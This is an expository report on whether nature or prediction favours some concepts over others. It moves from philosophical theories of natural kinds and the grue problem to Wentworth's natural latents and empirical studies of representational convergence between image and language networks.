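Boyd's theory gives "green" little support, since leaves, emeralds and painted doors have hardly anything else in common. It gives "emerald" more support, because emeralds share a crystal structure, and traces of chromium or vanadium make them absorb some wavelengths of light and look green. That mechanism has no known connection with the date on which anyone first examines a stone, so it supports the prediction that emeralds found in 2030 will be green rather than grue.

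A learner can discover a cluster by noticing which traits occur together and then testing why. For instance, a chemist can grow beryl crystals with and without chromium and compare their colours. This is more practical than waiting for a complete physics.

Clusters are also useful to a learner with little data. Thorn and Schurz (2024) argue in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* that natural properties are a more reliable basis for generalising when the sample is small. One likely reason is that members of a natural kind vary less. Suppose 98% of swans have webbed feet. About nine in ten random samples of five swans will contain only web-footed birds, which gives an estimate 2 percentage points too high. But if only half the members of a mixed group have webbed feet, three in eight samples of five will give an estimate wrong by at least 30 points.

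A 2010 article by Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira, quoted in Magnus's *NK≠HPC*, describes Boyd's theory as close to a consensus among philosophers of science, though Magnus argues that the popular version may not be Boyd's own. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the theory neglects many kinds. "Predator" may be an example. Biologists make useful generalisations about predators, but no shared mechanism makes both spiders and sharks hunt.

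### Several real classifications at once

Dupré's *promiscuous realism* holds that kinds are real but denies that there is only one correct way to divide things into them. Botanists used to place onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks and gardeners kept them apart from lilies. Botanists have since moved them to another family because of new evidence about their ancestry. Cooks had no reason to change their own grouping, because the reclassification did not affect how onions taste.

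Dupré finds the same variety within biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of how to assign organisms to species the "species problem". Three common criteria give different answers:

- **Interbreeding.** Organisms belong to the same species if they can breed with each other. This is useful for studying how genes spread, but it cannot be applied directly to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing.
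- **Ancestry.** Organisms belong to the same species if they form a single branch of the evolutionary tree. This covers bacteria, but somebody still has to decide how large a branch counts as a species.
- **Ecology.** Organisms belong to the same species if they occupy the same niche. Polar bears and brown bears live and feed very differently, so this criterion separates them, although they can produce fertile offspring together.

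Each criterion uses facts that biologists did not invent. In *Natural Kinds* (2007), Hacking similarly points out that facts about nature may make a class relevant to somebody, but he doubts that there is a general rule for identifying those classes. According to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, most biologists and philosophers prefer to treat a species as an individual, a single thing with a history, rather than as a kind, although Boyd's theory has led some to call species kinds again.

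Promiscuous realism could end up accepting almost any grouping, since somebody may have a use for it. Magnus discusses this problem in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality". The biological cases are not trivial, though, because two people who both ask about ancestry can be right or wrong about the answer, and no branch of the tree of life contains both swans and teapots. But nothing about the organisms gives them a reason to ask about ancestry instead of ecology. In this report's terms, the weights are neutral between observers who share a question.

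### Natural concepts as convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist and philosopher, proposes using a concept's shape to test whether it is natural. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, explains how researchers apply the idea to colour. They ask people how similar colour patches look, then place the patches as points in a space so that the distances match those judgements as closely as possible. The resulting space has three dimensions, which researchers can interpret as hue, saturation and brightness. A concept is a region of this space, and Gärdenfors holds that a natural concept must be *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region lies entirely within it.

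Convex concepts are economical. A learner can store one typical example of each colour and give a new patch the name of the nearest example. If p is the typical green and q the typical blue, a point x counts as green when

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|², which simplifies to 2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|².

The simplified condition puts all the green points on one side of a flat boundary, so the region is convex. More colours add more flat boundaries, and the region stays convex.

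"Grue" seems to fail this test. Let h measure a stone's hue, with negative numbers for green and positive ones for blue, and let t be the number of years after the start of 2030 that someone first examines it. A green stone with h = −1 and t = −3 is grue, and so is a blue one with h = 3 and t = 1. The point halfway between them, h = 1 and t = −1, represents a blue stone first examined before 2030, which is bleen.

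The result depends on the axes. Suppose we replace h with a coordinate that equals h for stones examined early and −h for all others. The grue stones are now exactly those with a negative coordinate, so they form a convex region, while the green stones occupy two opposite corners and don't form one. As with the labels that swap in 2030, the change loses no information. We can therefore use convexity to help choose concepts within a space, but not to choose the space itself.

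Gärdenfors can reply that people do not judge similarity by the new coordinate. This is true, which is why the theory works well as an account of human concepts. But the theory takes its weights from people's judgements, so it cannot also explain why those judgements are correct, and Gärdenfors does not claim that it can. Scholz describes Gärdenfors as an opponent of strong realism who thinks knowledge depends partly on practical interests such as survival.

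In *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, Olson gives perception a more ambitious role, arguing that we can see how things are alike before we have concepts for them. On this view, we can therefore see that green things resemble each other in a way that grue things need not. If so, a learner could perceive the right similarities directly, provided its senses respond to them.

### Would a learner find the kinds?

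Even if nature favours some groupings, a learner may have no evidence about which ones. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that the word "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. On a realist view, "jade" had always been a less natural grouping than "turquoise". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, before anyone knew this, it would have been odd to demand more caution in generalising about jade than about turquoise.

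Bas van Fraassen and others raise a similar problem for Lewis, arguing that scientists could reason perfectly, arrive at a true theory, and still be wrong about whether its basic words name natural properties. Someone whose language had a basic word for F would find "everything is F" simple. Defenders of Lewis reply that the mere possibility of a mistake does not prevent knowledge. They add that natural properties are easier to refer to, so a community whose basic words all named unnatural ones would be very unusual.

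In Dorr and Hawthorne's version of this idea, which comes close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a single word for figures that have three, four or five sides and no side over 50% longer than another. This is plausible, but the existence of natural properties does not imply it. It is a further claim about how minds acquire concepts, so it needs evidence about minds.

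Perception might provide the missing connection. *Can we have Justified Beliefs about Fundamental Properties?* proposes that the same properties cause the same experiences, and that even a probable link between the two would justify beliefs about which properties are fundamental. But the same experience can have different causes, as with the different surfaces that look equally green. Such exceptions need not defeat a probable link, but how often they arise depends on the observer's senses.

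Thorn and Schurz describe an observer, Tamara, whose sensor detects only whether things are grue. They argue that she should still expect new emeralds to be green once she learns the date and works out that her sample was green. Their argument requires that the sample be random and that the objects' intrinsic properties, such as their colour, not depend on which objects are sampled. Suppose Tamara picks 100 emeralds at random from 1,000 green ones and examines them before 2030, and nobody examines the rest until later. Every emerald in her sample is both green and grue, but only 10% of the 1,000 green emeralds are grue.

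On Thorn and Schurz's account, a learner with a large enough random sample can generalise even about quite contrived predicates, so it may not need natural ones. But the sample must be both large enough and random. Emeralds examined before 2030 are not a random sample of all the emeralds people will ever examine, and assuming that the date makes no difference to their colour already favours "green".

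Quine's appeal to natural selection explains how a learner could have roughly the right weights without knowing why they are right. But selection could only act on what happened to our ancestors, all of whom lived before 2030. A creature whose expectations followed "grue" would have found food and avoided predators just as well as one whose expectations followed "green". We can doubt that such a creature ever existed, because its brain would have needed some way of tracking the date, but that reason comes from the biology of brains, not from the record of which creatures survived.

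The argument also supports some human standards more than others. It is strongest for food, faces and medium-sized objects, where our ancestors' judgements affected their survival. Where a standard has since succeeded in science, as in chemistry, that success is better evidence for it than our ancestors' survival. People's impressions of which proteins are alike have little support of either kind until somebody checks them. Similarly, training a neural network favours weights that reduce its errors on the training data, which is a reason to trust those weights on similar inputs, but not necessarily on very different ones.

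Learners in different surroundings can also have good reasons for different weights. *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* describes an imaginary planet with several green suns and one blue one, where diamonds look green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun is up. The inhabitants have an everyday word, "grue", for things that behave this way, which we would translate as "white". On another planet, with a different arrangement of suns, people find "bleen" the natural category. A visitor who had to describe objects on either planet would have good reason to adopt the local categories, so they are not matters of taste.

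## Can the demands of prediction pick out the abstractions?

On the planets with coloured suns, the local words are useful because they help people predict what a diamond will look like later. So perhaps prediction can supply the weights without a list of natural kinds. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis rests on this idea, and starts from the observation that most facts about a thing don't affect anything far away.

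A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. Each of the cat's hairs also stirs the air a little, but noise swamps those effects before they reach the mouse, a nearby dog or the cat's owner, who all want different things from the cat. If so little information about the cat reaches anyone, minds with different goals have little choice about what to track.

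In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes a simpler case, a gas in a sealed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If the factor were 100, ten collisions would turn an error of one part in 10²⁰ into complete ignorance, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. But collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume. After a short time, those three numbers are all anyone can use to predict the motion of the gas. A superintelligence could do no better, because it would also start with some uncertainty. Wentworth therefore regards this as a fact about the gas and not about any particular mind.

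A more general result, which Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, covers anything passed along in many steps. Only information that survives nearly every step almost intact reaches the far end. For example, if each person in a chain flips a yes-or-no message 1% of the time, the message carries 0.92 bits after one step but only about 0.013 bits after a hundred.

### Weighting predicates by what they predict

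This suggests a rule for setting weights. Let X be one part of the world and Y another part, some distance away. We can weight each predicate of X by the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that it removes.

Suppose a chunk of gas is either hot or cold, and molecule seven in it is moving either left or right. All four combinations are equally likely. A distant chunk has the same temperature, but nothing about it depends on molecule seven.

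| Predicate of the first chunk | Information about the distant chunk |
|---|---|
| is hot | 1 bit |
| has molecule seven moving left | 0 bits |
| is hot or has molecule seven moving left, but not both | 0 bits |
| is hot or has molecule seven moving left, or both | 0.31 bits |

The third predicate has the same form as "white or swimming, but not both", which reversed the ranking of the birds, but it cannot reverse the ranking here. Someone who took the second and third predicates as basic could still define "is hot" as meeting exactly one of them, and would find that "is hot" carries one bit and their basic predicates carry none.

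The ugly duckling theorem still holds, since this rule gives up equal weights. But the rule takes its unequal weights from how the two chunks are related, not from the vocabulary someone uses to describe them. It still needs a set of probabilities and a choice of which other part of the world to predict.

### Natural latents

With David Lorell, Wentworth has turned the idea into a definition. Divide a system into two parts, X₁ and X₂. According to Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a latent variable Λ is *natural* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

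- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough on its own to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete description of X₁ mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂, but nobody could work it out from X₂. A constant, like the number 5, is redundant because anyone can work it out from anything, but it explains nothing that the parts have in common. A natural latent has to contain all the information that the parts share and nothing else.

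Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from either chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

An influence need not travel to the distant part. The typical DNA sequence of a tree species counts as information available far away because trees in different forests carry nearly the same sequence. This is true even though the sequence is hidden inside the trees, and biologists had a concept of it before they could read it.

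### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell want to know when one mind's concepts will translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may be completely different. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

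The exact case has a short proof. Suppose first that Alice's latent is natural.

- By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and both give Alice's latent.
- By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too.
- Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
- So each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

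For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since a complete description of one part always mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information.

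Real cases are only approximate, and the theorem allows for this. Let ε_med be the number of bits that the two parts still share once we know Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing either part alone. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

If the conditions fail slightly, translation therefore fails only slightly. The proven bound grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend using a few large parts. For instance, they would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than 1,000 separate observations.

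### A coin flipped 2,000 times

In their worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which face came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because nothing else connects them. The more common face is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

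The two batches disagree about the winner mainly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the winner is then close to a coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. So the second batch should leave about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. Since ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058, the theorem guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of bias can work out Carol's winning face with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

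The winning face is not a natural latent, because it accounts for only about one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the two batches share. If one batch has 900 heads, for example, we expect about 900 in the other.

The bias is a better candidate, but from a batch of 1,000 flips we can estimate it only to within a percentage point or two. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch, but the batches then share some information that the rounded number leaves out. More rounding therefore satisfies one condition better and the other worse, and the theorem does not specify how much rounding to accept.

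### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on four assumptions, and the weights come partly from them:

- Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of what they observe. Someone who expects blue emeralds in 2030 does not agree in this way with someone who expects green ones. The theorem can therefore help only after something else has settled the grue problem.
- They divide what they observe into the same parts.
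- Each has a latent that accounts for what the parts share, to within some tolerance. Somebody has to decide how many bits of error are few enough.
- A natural latent exists.

The last assumption often fails. An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be determined with certainty from each part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two thermometers that read "hot" or "cold" equally often and agree 90% of the time. No quantity that varies can be determined with certainty from each thermometer alone, so there is no exact natural latent. Alice could use the first thermometer's reading as an approximate latent, but if Bob uses the second's, he is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about hers, which contains only one bit. She could instead use a constant, which Bob would know with certainty, but it would explain none of the 0.53 bits of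 information the thermometers share.

### Regrouping the parts

The assumption about parts matters most for the question of neutrality, because changing the division can destroy a natural latent without changing any fact about the system. Take three independent fair coins, L, N₁ and N₂. The first part records L and N₁, and the second records L and N₂:

X₁ = (L, N₁) and X₂ = (L, N₂)

L is a natural latent, because each part contains it and the parts have nothing else in common. Now put the two records of L together, and the two noise coins together:

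Y₁ = (L, L) and Y₂ = (N₁, N₂)

The four records and their probabilities are unchanged, but Y₂ now carries no information about L, so redundancy fails and L is no longer a natural latent. The new parts share no information, so the only natural latent over them is a constant.

Chan, Lang and Jenner raise this problem in their critique of Wentworth's programme. They imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point, so each particle's position gives information about the other's. Physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundant information can disappear under that description. The rotated axes of the dot on the screen created the same problem for learners without labels.

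Wentworth replies that physics supplies the division. Things affect their neighbours directly and distant things only through what lies between, so the natural parts are patches of space and time. It would be perverse to use variables that scramble together patches from five different places, and no animal's senses do that by default. We can still choose how to describe each patch, but this is harmless because if we recode everything inside X₁ without losing information, we can still work out the same latent from it. Even swapping the labels "green" and "blue" from 2030 onwards doesn't change the latent, as long as each stone's date is recorded in the same part as its colour.

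This is a good reply for gases. If the two records of L are in different rooms, locality favours the first division over the second, and everyone can check which room a record is in. That makes the first division neutral between observers, although it is still weighted.

Chan, Lang and Jenner are less convinced. They point out that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it depends on particles in many places, and that a long series of small, overlapping local changes can add up to a change that mixes everything.

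Locality also doesn't settle how far apart the parts should be. In another of their examples, a spinning gear's speed is useful to someone standing a few feet away but lost in noise to someone in another galaxy. Whether the gear's speed is natural depends on the distance, and people care about gears because they live near them.

The reply is weakest for concepts with no obvious location. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on a bedroom floor, nobody could work out from the rug alone that there are three objects. We could look for the number in many different groups of three things instead, but somebody would have to choose those groups first.

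### Do the senses and goals of the observer matter?

The most useful variables for prediction might still depend on what someone wants to predict. For example, pressure seems useless to someone who cares only about where one molecule of the gas will be, since every molecule is as likely as any other to be in a given place.

Wentworth answers that someone who cares about a single molecule's position can do no better than use pressure, temperature and volume. Collisions soon destroy the information needed to track the molecule, and those three quantities then contain everything that person can know about its later position, even if that is very little. If they care about the tenth digit of its position, nothing will help them, including any abstraction.

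The answer depends on how precisely observers can measure the gas, and Wentworth accepts this. With precise enough instruments and a short enough wait, they could predict the molecule's position, and it would be worth tracking. Natural abstractions therefore depend on what an observer can detect. Wentworth expects the differences between observers to shrink as they become more capable, because they can build new instruments. For example, people have concepts of infrared and radio waves even though they cannot see either.

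*Abstractions are not Natural* uses a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels to argue that abstractions depend on goals. A program moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for a white outer rim and a black inner square. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". A program with plenty of memory could use a separate instruction for every pixel and form no categories. The essay concludes that minds share abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

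In a reply to the essay, Wentworth accepts only the condition about surroundings without qualification. Wentworth says that different senses make agreement harder, but that capable systems can overcome this. A lack of convergence between systems with different goals and constraints, he says, is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. This test applies only to systems with fairly general abilities. A narrower system might use only some of the natural abstractions, but it should not use a continuous range of alternatives.

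General ability matters because a capable agent often does not know in advance what it will need. In a board game where players learn how to win only near the end, good players spend the early turns gathering resources and information that would help with almost any goal. An agent that does not yet know its final goal similarly has reason to learn many abstractions, including some it will turn out not to need. It cannot do without abstractions altogether, because simulating every particle would take an impossible amount of computation.

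The pixel game is less damaging to the hypothesis than it looks. Each round starts from a random pattern, so no pixel carries information about any other, and a natural latent has nothing to capture. In a world like that, only goals could supply weights. If both programs played on the same board, learning the other's categories would help each program predict the other's moves. But goals could also supply the weights in any part of the real world where the available regularities are weak.

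The condition about general ability also needs an independent test. If two systems form different concepts, a defender can always say that one of them was not general enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how general the systems are before comparing their concepts.

### Does the gas depend on coarse-graining?

In *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), Margot Stakenborg challenges Wentworth's best example by arguing that even the variables describing a gas involve choices that the physics does not determine. Her argument concerns *coarse-graining*, which means grouping many detailed states and treating them as one.

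Entropy is the clearest case. Boltzmann's method calculates it by counting the detailed arrangements of molecules that fit a large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. Physicists therefore divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells, but classical mechanics does not fix the cells' size or shape. If physicists instead use the exact probabilities of every arrangement, the entropy never changes, so its growth appears only in the coarser description.

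Stakenborg adds that temperature has no single basis in the underlying physics. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but light, which contains no molecules, also has a temperature. The usual derivation for a gas assumes that its particles hardly interact, which is not true of liquids and solids.

These points count more against entropy than against energy. Collisions inside a sealed box conserve energy however we divide its states into cells. Halving the size of every cell adds the same amount to every entropy, so the differences between entropies stay the same. A cell of a different shape, such as "all the states in which molecule seven is in the left half of the box", would give a different large-scale description, but that description soon stops being useful for prediction. A natural latent only has to be recoverable from each part of the system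 in question, so it doesn't need the same physical basis everywhere.

But Stakenborg's argument does show that the example relies on a choice of timescale. Over a billionth of a second, the paths of individual molecules still matter. Over a day, heat leaks through the walls of any real box, so the starting energy is a poor guide to the final energy. The three numbers are the right summary for the times in between, which are the times people usually care about.

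Stakenborg also argues that people gather data with instruments built for human purposes, at scales that suit human senses, so machines trained on those data may agree because of how the data were gathered. One reader replied with results from a model that learned which things tend to occur close together in time. The model reached 97% accuracy in training when the dataset was small enough to memorise, but nothing it learned carried over to new cases. Its concepts did carry over when there was too much data to memorise, although its accuracy was then only about 43%. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal. The reader concluded that the world's structure in time constrains what a model learns, and that both sides were partly wrong.

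### The same information, divided differently

Alice and Bob may have different concepts even if all these assumptions hold and their natural latents contain the same information. For example, every patch of a spinning gear reveals the gear's speed, s, and its temperature, T. The pair (s, T) is therefore a natural latent over the patches, but so is the pair (s × T, s/T), since we can work out either pair from the other. Alice could have words for speed and temperature while Bob has words only for the product and the ratio. The theorem would guarantee that Alice could translate between her words and Bob's, but it would not make hers more natural.

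Wentworth mentions a partial solution in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, which is to see which components are natural over different parts of the world. If the gear is as warm as the air around it, for instance, the gear and the air share T but not s, so someone who knows only the state of the air can't work out s × T. This is a reason to treat temperature as a separate concept.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, is mainly about this kind of separation. As the review *Condensation* explains, Claude Shannon's standard theory of information is about how to store information when we have to store all of it. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) contrasts the two by saying that compression mashes everything together, whereas condensation sorts it into pieces that people can look up separately. A typical question should need only a few of the pieces.

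A single compressed file containing the coins L, N₁ and N₂ takes three bits, but someone who wants only X₁ may have to unpack the whole file. Separate files for X₁ and X₂ take four bits, because both contain L. One file for each coin takes three bits in total, and anyone who wants either X₁ or X₂ needs to read only two files. This last arrangement is best, and it makes the shared coin L a separate concept.

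According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the theory's central claim is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. Eisenstat's paper contains an "objectivity theorem" to this effect, which *Research Directions in Condensation* takes as a starting point. But the theory, like natural latents, begins with a given collection of variables. If people ask for Y₁ and Y₂ instead of X₁ and X₂, nobody needs L together with a noise coin, and the file for L no longer helps answer two different questions.

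Neither theory guarantees that a translation will be practical. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message contains the same information as the original, so the two are equivalent in information theory, but nobody could read the scrambled one. Alice's concept might likewise be a function of Bob's that is practically impossible to compute. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023, and the 2025 update still lists it as unsolved. The theory of natural latents explains a lot about which information a mind needs to pass around, but much less about the form that information should take or the laws connecting high-level variables.

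### Would minds use natural latents?

The translation theorem also leaves open whether any mind will use a natural latent, since it only covers what Alice should do if she wants to be understood. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), also by Wentworth, separates three reasons for favouring some concepts. A concept may translate reliably between minds, fit the structure of the environment (as temperature fits a gas), or be what training tends to produce inside a mind. Wentworth would like to show that all three reasons favour the same concepts.

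Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons a predictive system might use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share, which makes it useful to a system that must predict one part from another through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from every part, which makes it useful to a system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails. These reasons are plausible, but they are not proofs, and they might not apply to a network with plenty of capacity and reliable inputs.

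## Do neural networks converge on the same similarities?

Whether training gives different networks the same abstractions is partly an empirical question, because researchers can measure which inputs each network places close together. The best-known claim of convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. The hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world, and holds that better networks recover more of that world.

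Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks. They grouped the networks by how many visual tasks each did well and measured how similar the representations were within each group. The most capable networks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared image networks with text-only language models. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the image network and the captions to the language model. If the two models' similarities match, and the image network places a lighthouse near a harbour, the language model should place their captions near each other too. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the image networks. But the highest match score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

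### Two ways to score agreement

The score of 0.16 is a *neighbour overlap* (mKNN). To calculate it, we list the k nearest neighbours of each input in network A, do the same in network B, and find the share that appears on both lists. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for input i, the average over n inputs is

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 picture-caption pairs and set k to 10. A score of 0.16 means that inputs had an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours in common. Chance alone would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

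*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs at once. We first make a table K of the similarities between inputs in network A, and a table L for network B. Then we centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero, and calculate

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²),

where the bars mark the centred tables and the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if one centred table is a positive multiple of the other.

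The two measures can disagree even in very small cases. Suppose two networks each represent an input by a single number.

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 16 |

In both networks, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, C's nearest neighbour is B, and D's is C. Neighbour overlap with k = 1 is therefore 1, the maximum. But the gap between C and D is four times the gap between A and B in the first network and twelve times in the second. CKA, which also has a maximum of 1, is 0.97.

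A second pair of networks represents six inputs in two clumps. The first network places them at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and the second places the same inputs at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 0. CKA is 0.999, because the wide gap between the clumps outweighs the differences within them. Neighbour overlap is therefore perfect for the first pair of networks and 0 for the second, while CKA is slightly higher for the second pair. Raising k to 2 changes neighbour overlap for the clumped inputs from 0 to 1, because each input's two nearest neighbours are then the other members of its clump.

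Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, even among networks that took the same kind of input. They chose neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but it is about how much weight to give different similarities, and they made the choice after seeing the CKA results.

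The mathematical part of their case predicts more than shared neighbours. It describes an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the network gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If a and b occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, for example, the first term is log 10. Two events coincide equally often whether somebody photographs them or describes them, so an image network and a language model would agree about every similarity in this world, including that between the orange and Bill Gates. Prediction would have set the weights. Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains, though, and Huh and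 colleagues accept that their proof does not cover this case.

### Agreement that comes from size alone

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that bigger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even when their representations share no structure. They call the two causes the width and depth confounders.

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width. Suppose two networks fill their lists with random numbers. Long random lists are nearly uncorrelated, so in each network every input is very similar to itself and to hardly anything else. Both similarity tables then have large numbers along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which CKA measures as agreement. For 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.2 at width 256 and about 0.5 at width 1,024. Neighbour overlap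 mostly avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually try every pairing and report the best score. Two networks with a depth of 12 layers each have 144 pairings, and two with a depth of 40 have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

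To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, recomputed the best score over all pairings of layers, and repeated this many times. They then took a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most about 5% of the time, and converted each real score s into

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s was below τ. Suppose a small language model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.23, so the large model's advantage has gone.

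They applied this to 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia and 204 pairings of an image network with a language model. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how well one set of points can be rotated and scaled onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The networks matched on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours.

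Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. The trend in CKA weakened but did not vanish, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive. Gröger and colleagues also caution that there is no true scale against which to check similarity scores.

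Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random numbers are a good guide to real networks, whose representations are highly structured. In their model, each object has a few attributes, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute, with its own weight for each. Ignoring noise and overlap between the directions, the similarity of two objects is

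Σ (weight in the first object × weight in the second),

summed over the attributes they share. Two objects with many attributes in common are close together in any good network, and two with none are far apart, whatever the exact weights. Networks can therefore agree on neighbours and still differ in their distances. A wider network also has more room to keep the directions apart, so some of the extra agreement between wide networks may be real.

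To support this, they used a sparse autoencoder to break each representation down into a small number of active features. These features often matched better between images and text than the raw representations did. This would help the natural abstraction hypothesis, because networks would share a list of attributes and differ only in how much each one counts. But the model starts from a fixed list of attributes, so it cannot explain why "white" is on the list and "white or swimming, but not both" is not.

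### Fifteen million pictures

The evidence for shared neighbours came from about a thousand pictures. In a set that small, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so two networks can share that neighbour just because there is no alternative. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model.

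Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 candidates, neighbour overlap was 0.135 at k = 10 and 0.058 at k = 1. With 15 million, it fell to 0.008 and 0.001. Pairs of networks that took the same kind of input, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the drop does not happen to every pair.

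Overlap was stable when k grew with the set so that it always covered the nearest 1% of candidates. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, and overlap on a group that large requires little more than shared broad categories. The original test, with ten neighbours out of 1,024, also covered about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse structure but organise the details differently. They compare the networks to animals as the biologist Jakob von Uexküll saw them, with each species living in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*.

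They also asked whether stronger language models were still moving closer to image networks. On a million pairs, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k covered 1% of the set. In the original setting, they tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those Huh and colleagues used. When they measured capability by reasoning and general knowledge, the earlier trend line predicted the recent models' scores less accurately than guessing their average would have. When they used tests closer to predicting the next word, the trend partly continued. The image network stayed the same in each comparison, so agreement might still grow if language and image networks improved together.

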